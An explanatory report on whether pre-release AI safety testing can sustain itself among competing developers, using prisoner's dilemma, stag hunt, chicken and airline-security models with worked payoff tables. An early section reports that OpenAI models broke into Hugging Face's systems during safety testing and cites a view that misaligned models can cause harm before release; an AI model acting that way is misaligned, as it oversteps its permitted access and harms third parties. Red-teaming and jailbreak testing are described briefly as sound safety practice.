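# Can pre-release safety testing sustain itself among competing AI developers?

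## What is pre-release safety testing, and why would one developer's choice depend on another's?

Pre-release safety testing means checking an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, and holding it back if it fails. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all do some of it. Testing takes money, staff, computing power and time, and these companies compete for the same customers, so whether one gains by testing can depend on whether its rivals test too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has exact terms for this.

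### What testing consists of and what it costs

Much of the work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model could help somebody do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a demanding version in which novices attempt the core steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model and some without. The gap in their success rates shows how much the model adds. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, tests the safeguards. Testers try to trick the model into answering requests it would normally refuse (a "jailbreak"), or retrain it slightly to see whether it stops refusing.

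Developers do much of this testing in-house and bring in outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute. How much outsiders can find depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its output, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them. Deeper access lets evaluators catch more dangers but creates more ways for trade secrets to leak.

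A test protects people only if a bad result can stop a release. Some developers have published frameworks that list worrying capabilities in advance and tie release decisions to test results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* offers developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess a model's risks, at a minimum before they put it on the market. If they find the risks unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess again.

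AI models can also do harm before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will do harm during training or internal tests anyway, so release is no longer the most important barrier. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if every developer tested its models before release.

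Safety testing takes skilled people, computing power, time and money, and the total is hard to estimate. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the full text of the same EU chapter (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI), calls for evaluators with a doctorate, three years of relevant work or something equivalent. It also calls for enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Testers get much less time in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some testers told Axios this July that they now get days where they used to get weeks. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp put the price of a single unpublished software vulnerability, one ingredient of a hard cybersecurity test, at $50,000 to $100,000. For a company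 racing to market, four weeks of testing may well be a greater burden than that expense.

Real developers choose how much to test. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, and often find only the obvious problems. The games below reduce this range to two choices, testing properly or skipping testing, which loses detail but makes the incentives much easier to see.

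### The vocabulary of interdependent choices

A *payoff* is the overall value of an outcome to a developer. Losing customers because of a delay lowers the payoff from testing, and avoiding an accident raises it. A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the rival does. If a rival is about to release without testing, and waiting would lose a developer more business than the tests are worth, the developer's best response is to skip them. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every developer is making a best response, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. Two developers who both test are in equilibrium if neither would gain by dropping its tests while the other kept testing.

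Testing decisions are *strategic complements* when a rival's testing raises a developer's gain from its own testing. For example, a four-week wait loses fewer customers if the rival is waiting too. They are *strategic substitutes* when a rival's testing lowers that gain, as when the rival finds and publishes a flaw that all developers' models share, leaving less to discover. In either case, the gain may or may not be large enough to cover the cost of testing.

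One developer's choice to test need not depend on another's. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which few people would buy whatever other carmakers did. Tests that catch comparable faults in AI systems make commercial sense regardless of what competitors do. The choice starts to depend on competitors when customers cannot see a test's benefit, or when the delay it causes lets another developer take the market.

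### Three games

In the tables below, each pair of numbers shows how the developer and its rival, in that order, rank an outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference.

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. For testing, it looks like this:

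| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival tests, a developer gets a payoff of 4 from skipping testing and 3 from testing. If its rival skips, the payoffs are 2 and 1. Skipping is better for each developer in either case, so both skip, even though both would prefer that both test. A promise to test will not hold unless something changes these payoffs.

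In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does the same.

| Stag hunt | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Developer skips | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each developer instead prefers to test when its rival does, perhaps because its own untested release could bring disaster on both, then it is an equilibrium for both to test. It is also an equilibrium for both to skip testing, because a developer that tests alone is delayed and still exposed to the other's untested system.

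Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Developer skips | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here the worst outcome is that neither developer tests, because two untested releases might cause a disaster that one alone would not. Each developer would rather the other test and accept the delay, but will test if the other clearly won't. There are two equilibria, and in each, one developer tests and the other doesn't.

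Developers' testing decisions are complements in the stag hunt and substitutes in chicken. They can be either in the prisoner's dilemma, because a rival's testing might reduce or increase a developer's loss from testing. As long as testing remains a loss, the developer skips it.

### Why "race to the bottom" does not name a game

People use "race to the bottom" for companies that cut safety work because their competitors are cutting it. The phrase describes the outcome, but not what each company would do if the others tested, which differs between the games. If a developer knew that its rival would test, it would test too in a stag hunt, but skip testing in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. If it knew that its rival would skip, it would test only in chicken. An observer who sees two companies skipping could therefore be looking at a prisoner's dilemma, the bad equilibrium of a stag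 hunt, or a game of chicken in which each company wrongly expected the other to test.

Some evidence suggests that real cases are this ambiguous. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks, to six standard two-player games. The model classified 604 entries as involving real strategic interaction and matched each of these to three games on average. The matching was deliberately inclusive, so the average reflects the method as much as the risks. The paper's own classification of examples is stronger evidence. It treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and a company can be in a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt at the same time.

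### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The public argument has mostly concerned whether to build very powerful AI fast, or at all. The case for treating this as a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much the winner gains. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human thinking in most work) could mean being behind permanently. He thought any agreement to hold back would be unstable because "breakout" from it is too easy. The commentator Hunter Ash contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons. He argued that a country can build a bomb and keep it as a deterrent, but building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. In his view, deterrence works only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

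Both passages appear in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that sets out to refute them. Its model has two sides that each build or hold back. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it either wins or loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, with the same risk of losing control. Write W for the value of winning and D for the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Building against a rival that holds back is then a bad bet once the probability of catastrophe exceeds

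W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race because that harm matters only when the other side builds. A prisoner's dilemma differs from a stag hunt in that each side is tempted to build even when the other does not. Part of Aschenbrenner's case is the fear that others will race ahead, and in a stag hunt that fear is what keeps people from cooperating. It is a good reason to expect an agreement to fail if nobody can verify it, but it does not make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

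*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a different model and also finds that the game can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt. In the model, two countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger than c and a coordination game when it is smaller. As an example with invented numbers, suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises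 a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The gain is then 20, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when c rises above 20.

Neither model can produce a game of chicken, because both assume that once one side races, the other adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things future work could change. Some arithmetic on their payoffs (not a published result) shows that changing it can produce chicken. Suppose accelerating still gains a country 20, but the shared harm is 5 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. Accelerating against a cautious rival then nets 15. Against an accelerating rival, it gains 20 but adds 35 to the harm, so the country does better to hold back.

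The two camps mostly agree about the structure but disagree about the numbers that go into it. The essay argues that the people in charge already take the danger seriously enough, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. But the choice depends on the decision-maker's own payoffs. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning enormously, which raises the threshold. An article in Time makes the more general point that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune can have different stakes from society's. This seems to be the best argument left for the prisoner's dilemma side, since the decision-maker may bear only a small share of a vast harm.

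*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "This is probably the best argument left to the prisoner's dilemma side: the harm may be vast while the decision-maker's share of it is not."*

Companies can race hard even when racing is against their own interests, so their racing doesn't show that it benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

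A developer that tests still releases its system, only later, so it gives up much less than a country that abandons AGI. Testing also removes less of the danger than not building does. The answer for building therefore doesn't carry over to testing, and a company could face a prisoner's dilemma over speed and a stag hunt over whether to test.

### Expectations that make themselves true

An expectation is self-fulfilling when it makes itself true by changing which choice is best. In the stag hunt table, a developer that expects its rival to skip testing gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing, so it skips. If the rival reasons the same way, both skip and both expectations are correct. If each had expected the other to test, both would have tested and been right, even with the same technology and market.

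The other games lack this property. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that expects its rival to skip testing will be right, but the rival would have skipped it anyway. In chicken, a developer that expects its rival to skip testing has a reason to test.

Askell, Brundage and Clark had something like the stag hunt in mind when they wrote for OpenAI that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will. They said growing trust can draw more companies into cooperating, while one company's loss of trust can lead it, and then others, to stop. On this view, how people talk about the race can affect it, and the article in Time warns that calling AI an arms race strengthens the case for racing. That description wouldn't change any developer's best response in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, a developer that believes the description expects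 its rivals to skip testing and so has a reason to skip it too.

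## When does a rival's testing make a developer's own testing more worthwhile?

When a developer learns that its rival will test, its own testing may become more worthwhile, become less worthwhile, or be unaffected. The result depends on several factors, which can have opposite effects. Economists worked out the most important one while studying airport security.

### Disasters that spread

In December 1988, terrorists in Malta used an airline with minimal security to check in a bag containing a bomb. Handlers transferred the bag at Frankfurt and again at Heathrow, where it went onto Pan Am flight 103. Nobody inspected it at either airport because staff assumed it had been inspected in Malta. The bomb exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) use the case in *Interdependent Security* to show that an airline can screen its own passengers' bags carefully and still lose a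 plane to a bag that another airline accepted. According to Brookings' *Interdependent Security*, the price of X-ray and explosive-detection equipment had deterred some airlines from using it routinely.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the problem as a game in which two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Neither screens bags transferred from the other. In the paper's example, screening costs 95, and an airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. An airline also has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a transferred bag if the other airline doesn't screen.

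Screening saves an airline an expected 100 if the other airline screens, but only 80 if it doesn't, because in a fifth of the cases where screening would have stopped a bomb, a transferred bag destroys the plane anyway. Screening costs between 80 and 100, so each airline does best to copy the other. If p is the probability of a bomb in the airline's own bags, q is the probability of one in a transferred bag and D is the loss, screening is worth pD when the other airline screens and p(1 − q)D when it doesn't. The difference is pqD, which is 20 here.

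*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to a general class of threats that can strike only once, and the effect depends on that feature. If every bomb added to the damage, screening would save an airline 100 whatever the other airline did. For AI, the argument therefore applies to a catastrophe that would destroy both companies, but not to lawsuits and embarrassing answers, where each failure adds to the damage.

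### The condition for two developers

The same reasoning gives a condition for AI developers, illustrated here with arithmetic on an invented example, not a published result. Two developers each have a stake V = 100 in the future of their business. An untested release destroys both stakes with probability p = 0.3, and the two systems' flaws are independent. Testing removes the danger from a developer's own system and costs c = 16. If only one developer tests, the other, the skipper, gets a head start by releasing earlier. The skipper gains G and the tester loses L. Suppose for now that G and L both equal 10, because customers worth 10 move from the tester to the skipper.

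| Developer's payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | V − c = 84 | (1 − p)V − c − L = 44 |
| Developer skips | (1 − p)V + G = 80 | (1 − p)²V = 49 |

If the rival tests, a developer gains pV − c − G by testing, which is 4. If the rival skips, it gains p(1 − p)V − c − L, which is −5. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

p²V + L − G.

When this is positive, the developers' decisions are strategic complements, and in the example it is 9. The term p²V corresponds to pqD in the airlines' case, with q equal to p because each developer's flaw is as dangerous to its rival as to itself.

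The condition determines only whether a rival's testing raises or lowers a developer's gain from testing, not whether that gain is positive. If testing cost 40, the rival's testing would still add 9 to the gain, but this would only raise it from −29 to −20, so the developer would skip testing either way.

If tests in the example catch only half of the dangerous flaws, p²V falls to 2.25, a quarter of its original value, because the effect depends on both developers' tests working. Hurried testing therefore provides less protection and also makes each developer's testing add less to the value of the other's.

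The more rivals a developer has, the more the value of its testing depends on whether they test too. Before any costs, testing is worth 30 to a developer if everyone else tests, 21 if one rival skips it, and about 7 if four do. The number of partners that skip screening matters much less to an airline. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, being the only airline to screen is worth 80 with one partner and about 82 with nine, because a dangerous bag goes to only one of them. An AI system that helps somebody start a pandemic endangers every developer at once, as a virus on one computer can endanger a whole network. In *Interdependent Security*, the journal version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) find that a company may gain less from protecting itself as more of the others go unprotected, and in some cases gains almost nothing.

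### Does waiting cost less when the rival waits too?

When a rival also waits to test, a developer loses fewer customers by waiting, but it gives up the customers it could have taken by releasing first. In the worked example, a developer that tests loses customers worth 10 (L) if its rival skips testing, and passes up a gain of customers worth 10 (G) if its rival tests. L and G cancel out, so the effect on customers doesn't make testing more worthwhile when the rival tests too.

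Competition can make a developer's own testing more worthwhile when its rival tests, but only if falling behind hurts a developer more than getting ahead helps it. That could be true of a young company that would lose its funding if it came second. It could also be true where impatient customers leave the late developer for a third product, because the late developer then loses more than its rival gains.

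The opposite happens when a developer can gain a lot by releasing before a slow rival. The first company to release might attract people who have never used such a product, so its gain wouldn't come from the rival's customers. G would then exceed L. In the example, G would have to exceed L by more than 9 to outweigh the shared disaster. If G were 25 and L stayed at 10, a developer would lose 11 by testing against a testing rival and 5 by testing against a skipping one. It would skip in both cases, but it would have more to gain from skipping if its rival tested.

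### Customers, regulators and the supply of tests

When one company publishes test results, customers may start asking its rival for the same. Heal and Kunreuther's *Social Reinforcement* studies this pattern in general, including bandwagons and products that become more useful as more people use them. In the worked example, suppose customers will pay less for an untested system once they can buy a tested one, and that this costs a developer 10 if it alone skips testing. That developer no longer gains by skipping, and the rival's testing now raises the gain from testing by 19 instead of 9. This works only if customers can tell who has tested and care about it. Many of the dangers that developers test for fall on people who never bought the product, so customers may care much less about those dangers than about reliability.

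Regulators can also give a developer more reason to test when a rival does. If one developer shows that a demanding test is feasible, an official may find it harder to accept another's claim that the test is impractical. A law that requires everyone to test does not have this effect, because it penalises a developer for skipping tests whether or not its rival runs them.

A rival's testing can also change what testing costs. An evaluation company that has built a difficult biology test for one client can sell it to the next for less, and developers can reuse published methods. Each dollar a developer saves this way makes its own testing a dollar more worthwhile. These savings are more likely over the next few years than in the next month, because qualified evaluators may be scarce in the short run. If they are, two developers that both want them will bid up their fees or get less of their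 time, which makes testing less worthwhile for each.

### When one developer's tests protect both

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and a company that learns of it can block it. One company's test can therefore make a rival's system safer, although this report has so far assumed that a test improves only the tester's own.

Suppose that each developer's tests also reveal the flaw in its rival's system with probability s, in time for the rival to fix it. If one developer tests and the other skips, the skipper's system now destroys both stakes with probability p(1 − s). A developer gains p(1 − s)V − c − G by testing if its rival tests, and p(1 + s − p)V − c − L if its rival skips. A higher s lowers the first gain, because a testing rival might have found the developer's flaw anyway, and raises the second, because the developer's tests might also find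 the rival's flaw. If G = L, a rival's testing makes a developer's own testing more worthwhile only when s is below p/2, which is 0.15 in the worked example.

At s = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| Developer's payoff | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 84 | 59 |
| Developer skips | 95 | 49 |

A developer does better to skip testing if its rival tests (95 versus 84) and to test if its rival skips (59 versus 49), so this is a game of chicken. In a narrow range of s between the original game and this one, from about 0.13 to 0.17, a developer does better to skip whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

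Whether s reaches the seemingly low threshold of 0.15 depends partly on how quickly harm would occur, because the developer that skips testing releases first. If its system could do irreparable harm in its first week, a discovery four weeks later would be useless, but the discovery may well come in time if the danger is that criminals will slowly learn to misuse the system. The value of s also depends on whether the tester tells its rival what it found and whether the rival acts on it.

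The threshold is higher if the two systems share their flaws. Suppose that either both are dangerous or neither is. If developers don't share findings, one that tests alone gets no protection, because the same flaw in its rival's system will ruin both. The rival's testing then raises the value of a developer's own testing by pV = 30 instead of 9, and s has to exceed 0.5 to reverse this effect. Developers that build similar systems and keep their findings secret therefore have the most to gain from testing together. But findings also carry over more easily between similar systems, so s is probably higher for these developers.

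In the economics of security, Heal and Kunreuther contrast ordinary baggage screening with protection that works against everyone's failures, such as a fully effective vaccine or El Al's practice of checking transferred bags as well as its own. Other people's precautions make that kind of protection less necessary. With the numbers from the two-airline example, checking every bag is worth 280 to an airline if its partner doesn't screen but only 100 if the partner does. Their other example is research, where a company that can learn from a competitor's discovery has less reason to pay for its own. A dangerous-capability test resembles ordinary screening if it leads only to a fix in the developer's own model, and research if the developer publishes what it learned.

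When one firm spends money to prevent ordinary errors, it can make a rival's safety spending less worthwhile, even if the two share no knowledge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build products on one company's language model. Safety spending reduces accidents, which lowers a firm's cost for each unit it sells. Tsoy's profit formula implies that a rival that lowers its costs this way takes sales from the firm, which then has fewer units on which to save. With invented numbers for two firms selling moderately similar products, a rival that cuts its unit cost by a quarter lowers the firm's return on further safety spending by about 6%. Even so, Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

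### Waiting to see what happens to the rival

A company can also learn from a rival that doesn't test, by watching what happens when the rival releases its system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) combines this learning with the advantage of going first. In its model, two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release its system at once, or test it for one period and release it in the next if the tests find no problem. An early release shows for certain whether the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm pays for the harm it is liable for and withdraws it. If the system is safe, the firm keeps more than half of the market when the other firm arrives.

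Choi and colleagues mostly analyze cases where an early release loses money on average in the first period, so a firm would do it only to improve its later position. If tests are perfect, a firm learns nothing from its rival's release. But if both release early, they split the market, so each bears only half the expected loss, while the advantage of not coming second stays the same. Each firm therefore has more reason to do what its rival does, whether that is releasing early or waiting to test. Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by the fear of missing out when both firms would have been willing to wait but rush to release anyway.

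Now suppose that tests are imperfect and that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A firm can then learn whether its own system is safe from a rival's early release, while the rival takes the risk. If the firm's own tests are poor enough, this benefit outweighs the smaller loss from releasing together, and the firm prefers to wait when its rival releases early.

Putting invented numbers into their formulas shows both patterns. In this example, a safe system earns 1 per period for a firm with the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its owner 1, and both systems are unsafe with probability 0.6. The two periods count equally. The table gives the firm's gain from releasing early instead of testing.

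| | Rival waits and tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests; first firm keeps 80% of the market | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Tests catch 70% of unsafe systems; first firm keeps 70% | +0.03 | −0.02 |

In the top row, each firm copies the other, while in the bottom row, one firm releases early and the other waits to see what happens. The change in the first firm's market share affects how attractive early release is overall, but it doesn't cause this reversal, because the advantage of going first adds the same amount to both columns, as in the worked example with G = L.

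Choi and colleagues find that when systems' flaws are only partly related, a rival's early release makes a firm more inclined to release its own system if the firm learns more from its own tests than it would from the rival's experience. They also identify a reason to wait that involves no learning. A rival that releases an unsafe system has to withdraw it, and a firm that waited can then have the market to itself.

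Better tests could thus help turn substitutes into complements, by giving developers less reason to treat a rival's customers as test subjects. This argument works only for accidents that the industry survives, because Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing a system ends the harm and that a rival's accident costs the waiting firm nothing. If the first accident can ruin both firms, waiting to learn from it is a poor plan, and the airline argument applies instead. Choi and colleagues also assume that test results stay private, so a firm can learn from its rival's release but not from its rival's tests.

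### How far do rivals follow a lab that slows down?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how strong these responses might be. It models the speed of research and holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so it applies to testing only to the extent that testing slows a developer down. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three, but a lab that reaches very advanced AI sooner has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

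Gan sets the numbers in a hypothetical scenario so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on this research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures aren't estimates of the real risk. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three labs jointly, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three labs cut to 0.06%, the risk would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. Smaller cuts achieve a similar proportion. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46%, and the risk falls by 30% as much as it would if all three labs cut to 10%.

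Whether rivals slow down when one lab does depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When one lab slows, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But with three or more labs, extra speed also improves their odds more than it did before, which gives them a reason to speed up. Gan shows that rivals respond to a small cut in speed by slowing down if the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps even if it loses, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, the rival always slows down too. With three, rivals do so only if the prize is more than 3 times that value, and with four, only if it is more than 8 times. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize of exactly 3 times that value, so the rivals ignore a very small cut and respond only to larger ones.

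The prize also explains much of the racing. Removing the prize from the model closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but only 39% if each lab already takes full account of the danger its own research adds. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

Safety work can speed up the race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no limits on speed. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by raising the share used for research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%, but the same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%. Tests that make AI safer might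 likewise encourage developers to take more risks elsewhere.

One feature of Gan's model casts doubt on how strongly a shared disaster links developers' choices. In the model, the shared danger alone gives no lab a reason to change speed when another does. A reckless rival makes a lab less likely to survive to enjoy its profits, but this reduces the rewards of going fast and of going slowly by the same proportion.

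The worked example gives a different result because testing costs a fixed sum, which the developer pays even if disaster follows. Without the head start, and with testing at a fixed cost of 25, a developer tests if its rival tests (a payoff of 75 against 70) and skips if its rival skips (49 against 45). If testing instead costs 25% of whatever the developer has left after any disaster, the payoffs from testing and skipping are 75 and 70 if the rival tests, and 52.5 and 49 if it skips, so the developer tests in both cases. Evaluators' fees and computing power resemble the fixed sum, since a developer pays for them before it knows whether disaster will happen. Income lost to a delay is closer to the percentage, because a disaster would have wiped out that income anyway. If most of the cost of testing comes from delay, a rival's recklessness gives a developer less reason to skip its own tests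 than the airline example suggests.

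## How can testing by everyone and testing by no one both sustain themselves?

In the worked example, testing by both developers and testing by neither are both equilibria. As before, each developer has a stake V = 100, an untested release destroys both stakes with probability p = 0.3, testing costs c = 16, and a lone tester loses a head start worth h = 10. The example's figures are arithmetic, not published findings.

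### Two equilibria in the worked example

These numbers give a developer the following payoffs.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from testing | 84 | 44 |
| Payoff from skipping | 80 | 49 |
| Gain from testing | +4 | −5 |

If both developers are testing, one that stopped would gain 26, with 16 saved on tests and 10 from new customers. It would also take on a 30% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 30, so it would end up 4 worse off and keeps testing. If both are skipping tests, one that started would give up the same 26. Testing would reduce its expected loss by only 21, because in 30% of cases the rival's system would destroy the 100 at stake anyway. It would end up 5 worse off, so it keeps skipping. Each developer does best by doing what the other does, so the example has a *high-testing equilibrium*, where both test, and a *low-testing equilibrium*, where both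 skip.

Both developers prefer the high-testing equilibrium. Each has 84 there instead of 49, and the chance of a disaster is zero instead of 51%. Kunreuther and Heal prove in their general model from 2004 that, for dangers of this kind, every firm does better under universal protection than under universal neglect whenever both are equilibria. The worked example shows why. If the rival tests, testing (84) must beat skipping (80), because otherwise the high-testing outcome would not be an equilibrium. Skipping is in turn better when the rival tests (80) than when the rival also skips (49), because a rival that tests is less dangerous. Their model has no head start, but adding one only widens the gap between 80 and 49, since a developer that skips gets a head start only over a rival that tests.

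### How confident a developer has to be

Developers often have to decide before they know what the rival will do. Let r be the probability, in a developer's own estimate, that its rival will test. Its expected gain from testing is

4r − 5(1 − r) = 9r − 5,

which is positive when r is above 5/9, or about 56%. This is the *adoption threshold*. Since it is above one half, a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to test or skip does slightly better by skipping, which is the idea behind a concept called risk dominance.

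The threshold is very sensitive to the full cost of testing, c + h, which is everything a developer gives up by testing. Each extra point of full cost raises the threshold by about 11 percentage points. If the full cost were 22 instead of 26, an 11% chance that the rival tests would be enough, but at 29 a developer would have to be 89% sure.

In a third equilibrium, each developer tests with probability 5/9 and expects a payoff of about 66 whether it tests or skips. Real companies probably wouldn't stay there, because a developer does best by always testing if it thinks the other's chance of testing is even slightly above 5/9, and by skipping if it thinks the chance is slightly below.

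*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game that has the same three equilibria when its two developers can only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. The danger is different, because an unsafe developer risks losing everything it has earned but does its rival no harm. Two safe developers get 59 each, and a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe developer that escapes disaster gets 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one. Both developers being safe is an equilibrium, and so is both being unsafe, when the chance of disaster is between about 51.5% and 92%. These payoffs imply an adoption threshold of 68% when the chance of disaster is 60%, and of 40% when it is 70%.

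The developers' choices are complements in this game even though one developer's disaster doesn't spread to others. A developer can earn 53.6 more if its rival is cautious, whether or not it is cautious itself. But an incautious developer may lose that extra income along with everything else, so a rival's caution is worth more to a cautious developer.

### The range of costs that allows both equilibria

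Both equilibria exist when the full cost of testing lies between the benefit of testing when no rival tests and the benefit when all rivals do. For two identical developers, the condition is

p(1 − p)V < c + h < pV.

In the example, the full cost is 26, which falls within the required range of 21 to 30. Kunreuther and Heal, whose model has no head start, prove the condition for any number of firms and show that it must hold for each firm separately. The table shows the outcome at every cost of testing, with the head start fixed at 10.

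| Cost of testing (c) | Best response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11 | Test, whatever the rival does | Both test |
| 11 to 20 | Do what the rival does | Both test or both skip |
| 20 to 51 | Skip, whatever the rival does | Both skip, though both would prefer that both test |
| Above 51 | Skip, whatever the rival does | Both skip, and both prefer it |

The third row is a prisoner's dilemma, and it covers a much wider range of costs than the row with two equilibria. Calling testing a stag hunt therefore assumes that its cost falls in the narrower range, and with only two developers that assumption could easily be wrong. The boundary at 51 reflects only the developers' own stakes. People outside the industry would also suffer in the disaster, so they might want testing even if it cost far more.

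More dangerous technology does not necessarily remove the low-testing equilibrium. Being the only tester is worth p(1 − p)V, which peaks at 25 when p is one half, so if testing has a full cost of 26, no level of danger makes it worthwhile to test alone. At p = 0.9, testing is worth 90 to a developer whose rival tests, but 9 to one whose rival skips. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by contrast, universal safety is the only equilibrium once the chance of disaster passes 92%, because a developer's own caution protects it completely. Evidence that AI is more dangerous might therefore persuade a company to test if it fears its own accidents, but have little effect if it expects a rival to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

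If the developers' costs differ, one developer's choice can determine what both do. Suppose one has cheaper tests, so that its full cost is 19. It tests whatever the other does. The other, still at 26, can then be sure its rival will test, so it tests too, and the low-testing equilibrium disappears. If instead one developer's full cost is 35, it skips testing whatever the other does, and the other skips too. In the airline game, Kunreuther and Heal also find equilibria in which one firm protects itself and the other doesn't, but only if their costs are far enough apart. In the worked example, one developer's full cost would have to be below 21 and the other's above 30.

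### Five developers

Suppose there are five developers, each with a stake of 100, and each skipper takes customers worth 2.5 from each tester. A developer that switches from testing to skipping then gains 10 in customers however many of its four rivals test, so h stays fixed at 10. If k rivals skip, the chance that none of their systems causes a disaster is (1 − p)^k, and a developer's gain from testing is

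pV(1 − p)^k − c − h.

| Rivals that skip (k) | Benefit of testing | Gain at a full cost of 26 | Gain at a full cost of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +4 | +16 |
| 1 | 21 | −5 | +7 |
| 2 | 14.7 | −11.3 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 10.3 | −15.7 | −3.7 |
| 4 | 7.2 | −18.8 | −6.8 |

At a full cost of 26, if one of five developers is sure to skip testing, testing becomes a losing choice for the other four. If each rival tests independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed 88% for testing to be worthwhile, compared with 77% for three developers and 56% for two. Lower testing costs make the high-testing outcome more robust. At a full cost of 14, testing is still worthwhile, though only just, when two of the four rivals skip.

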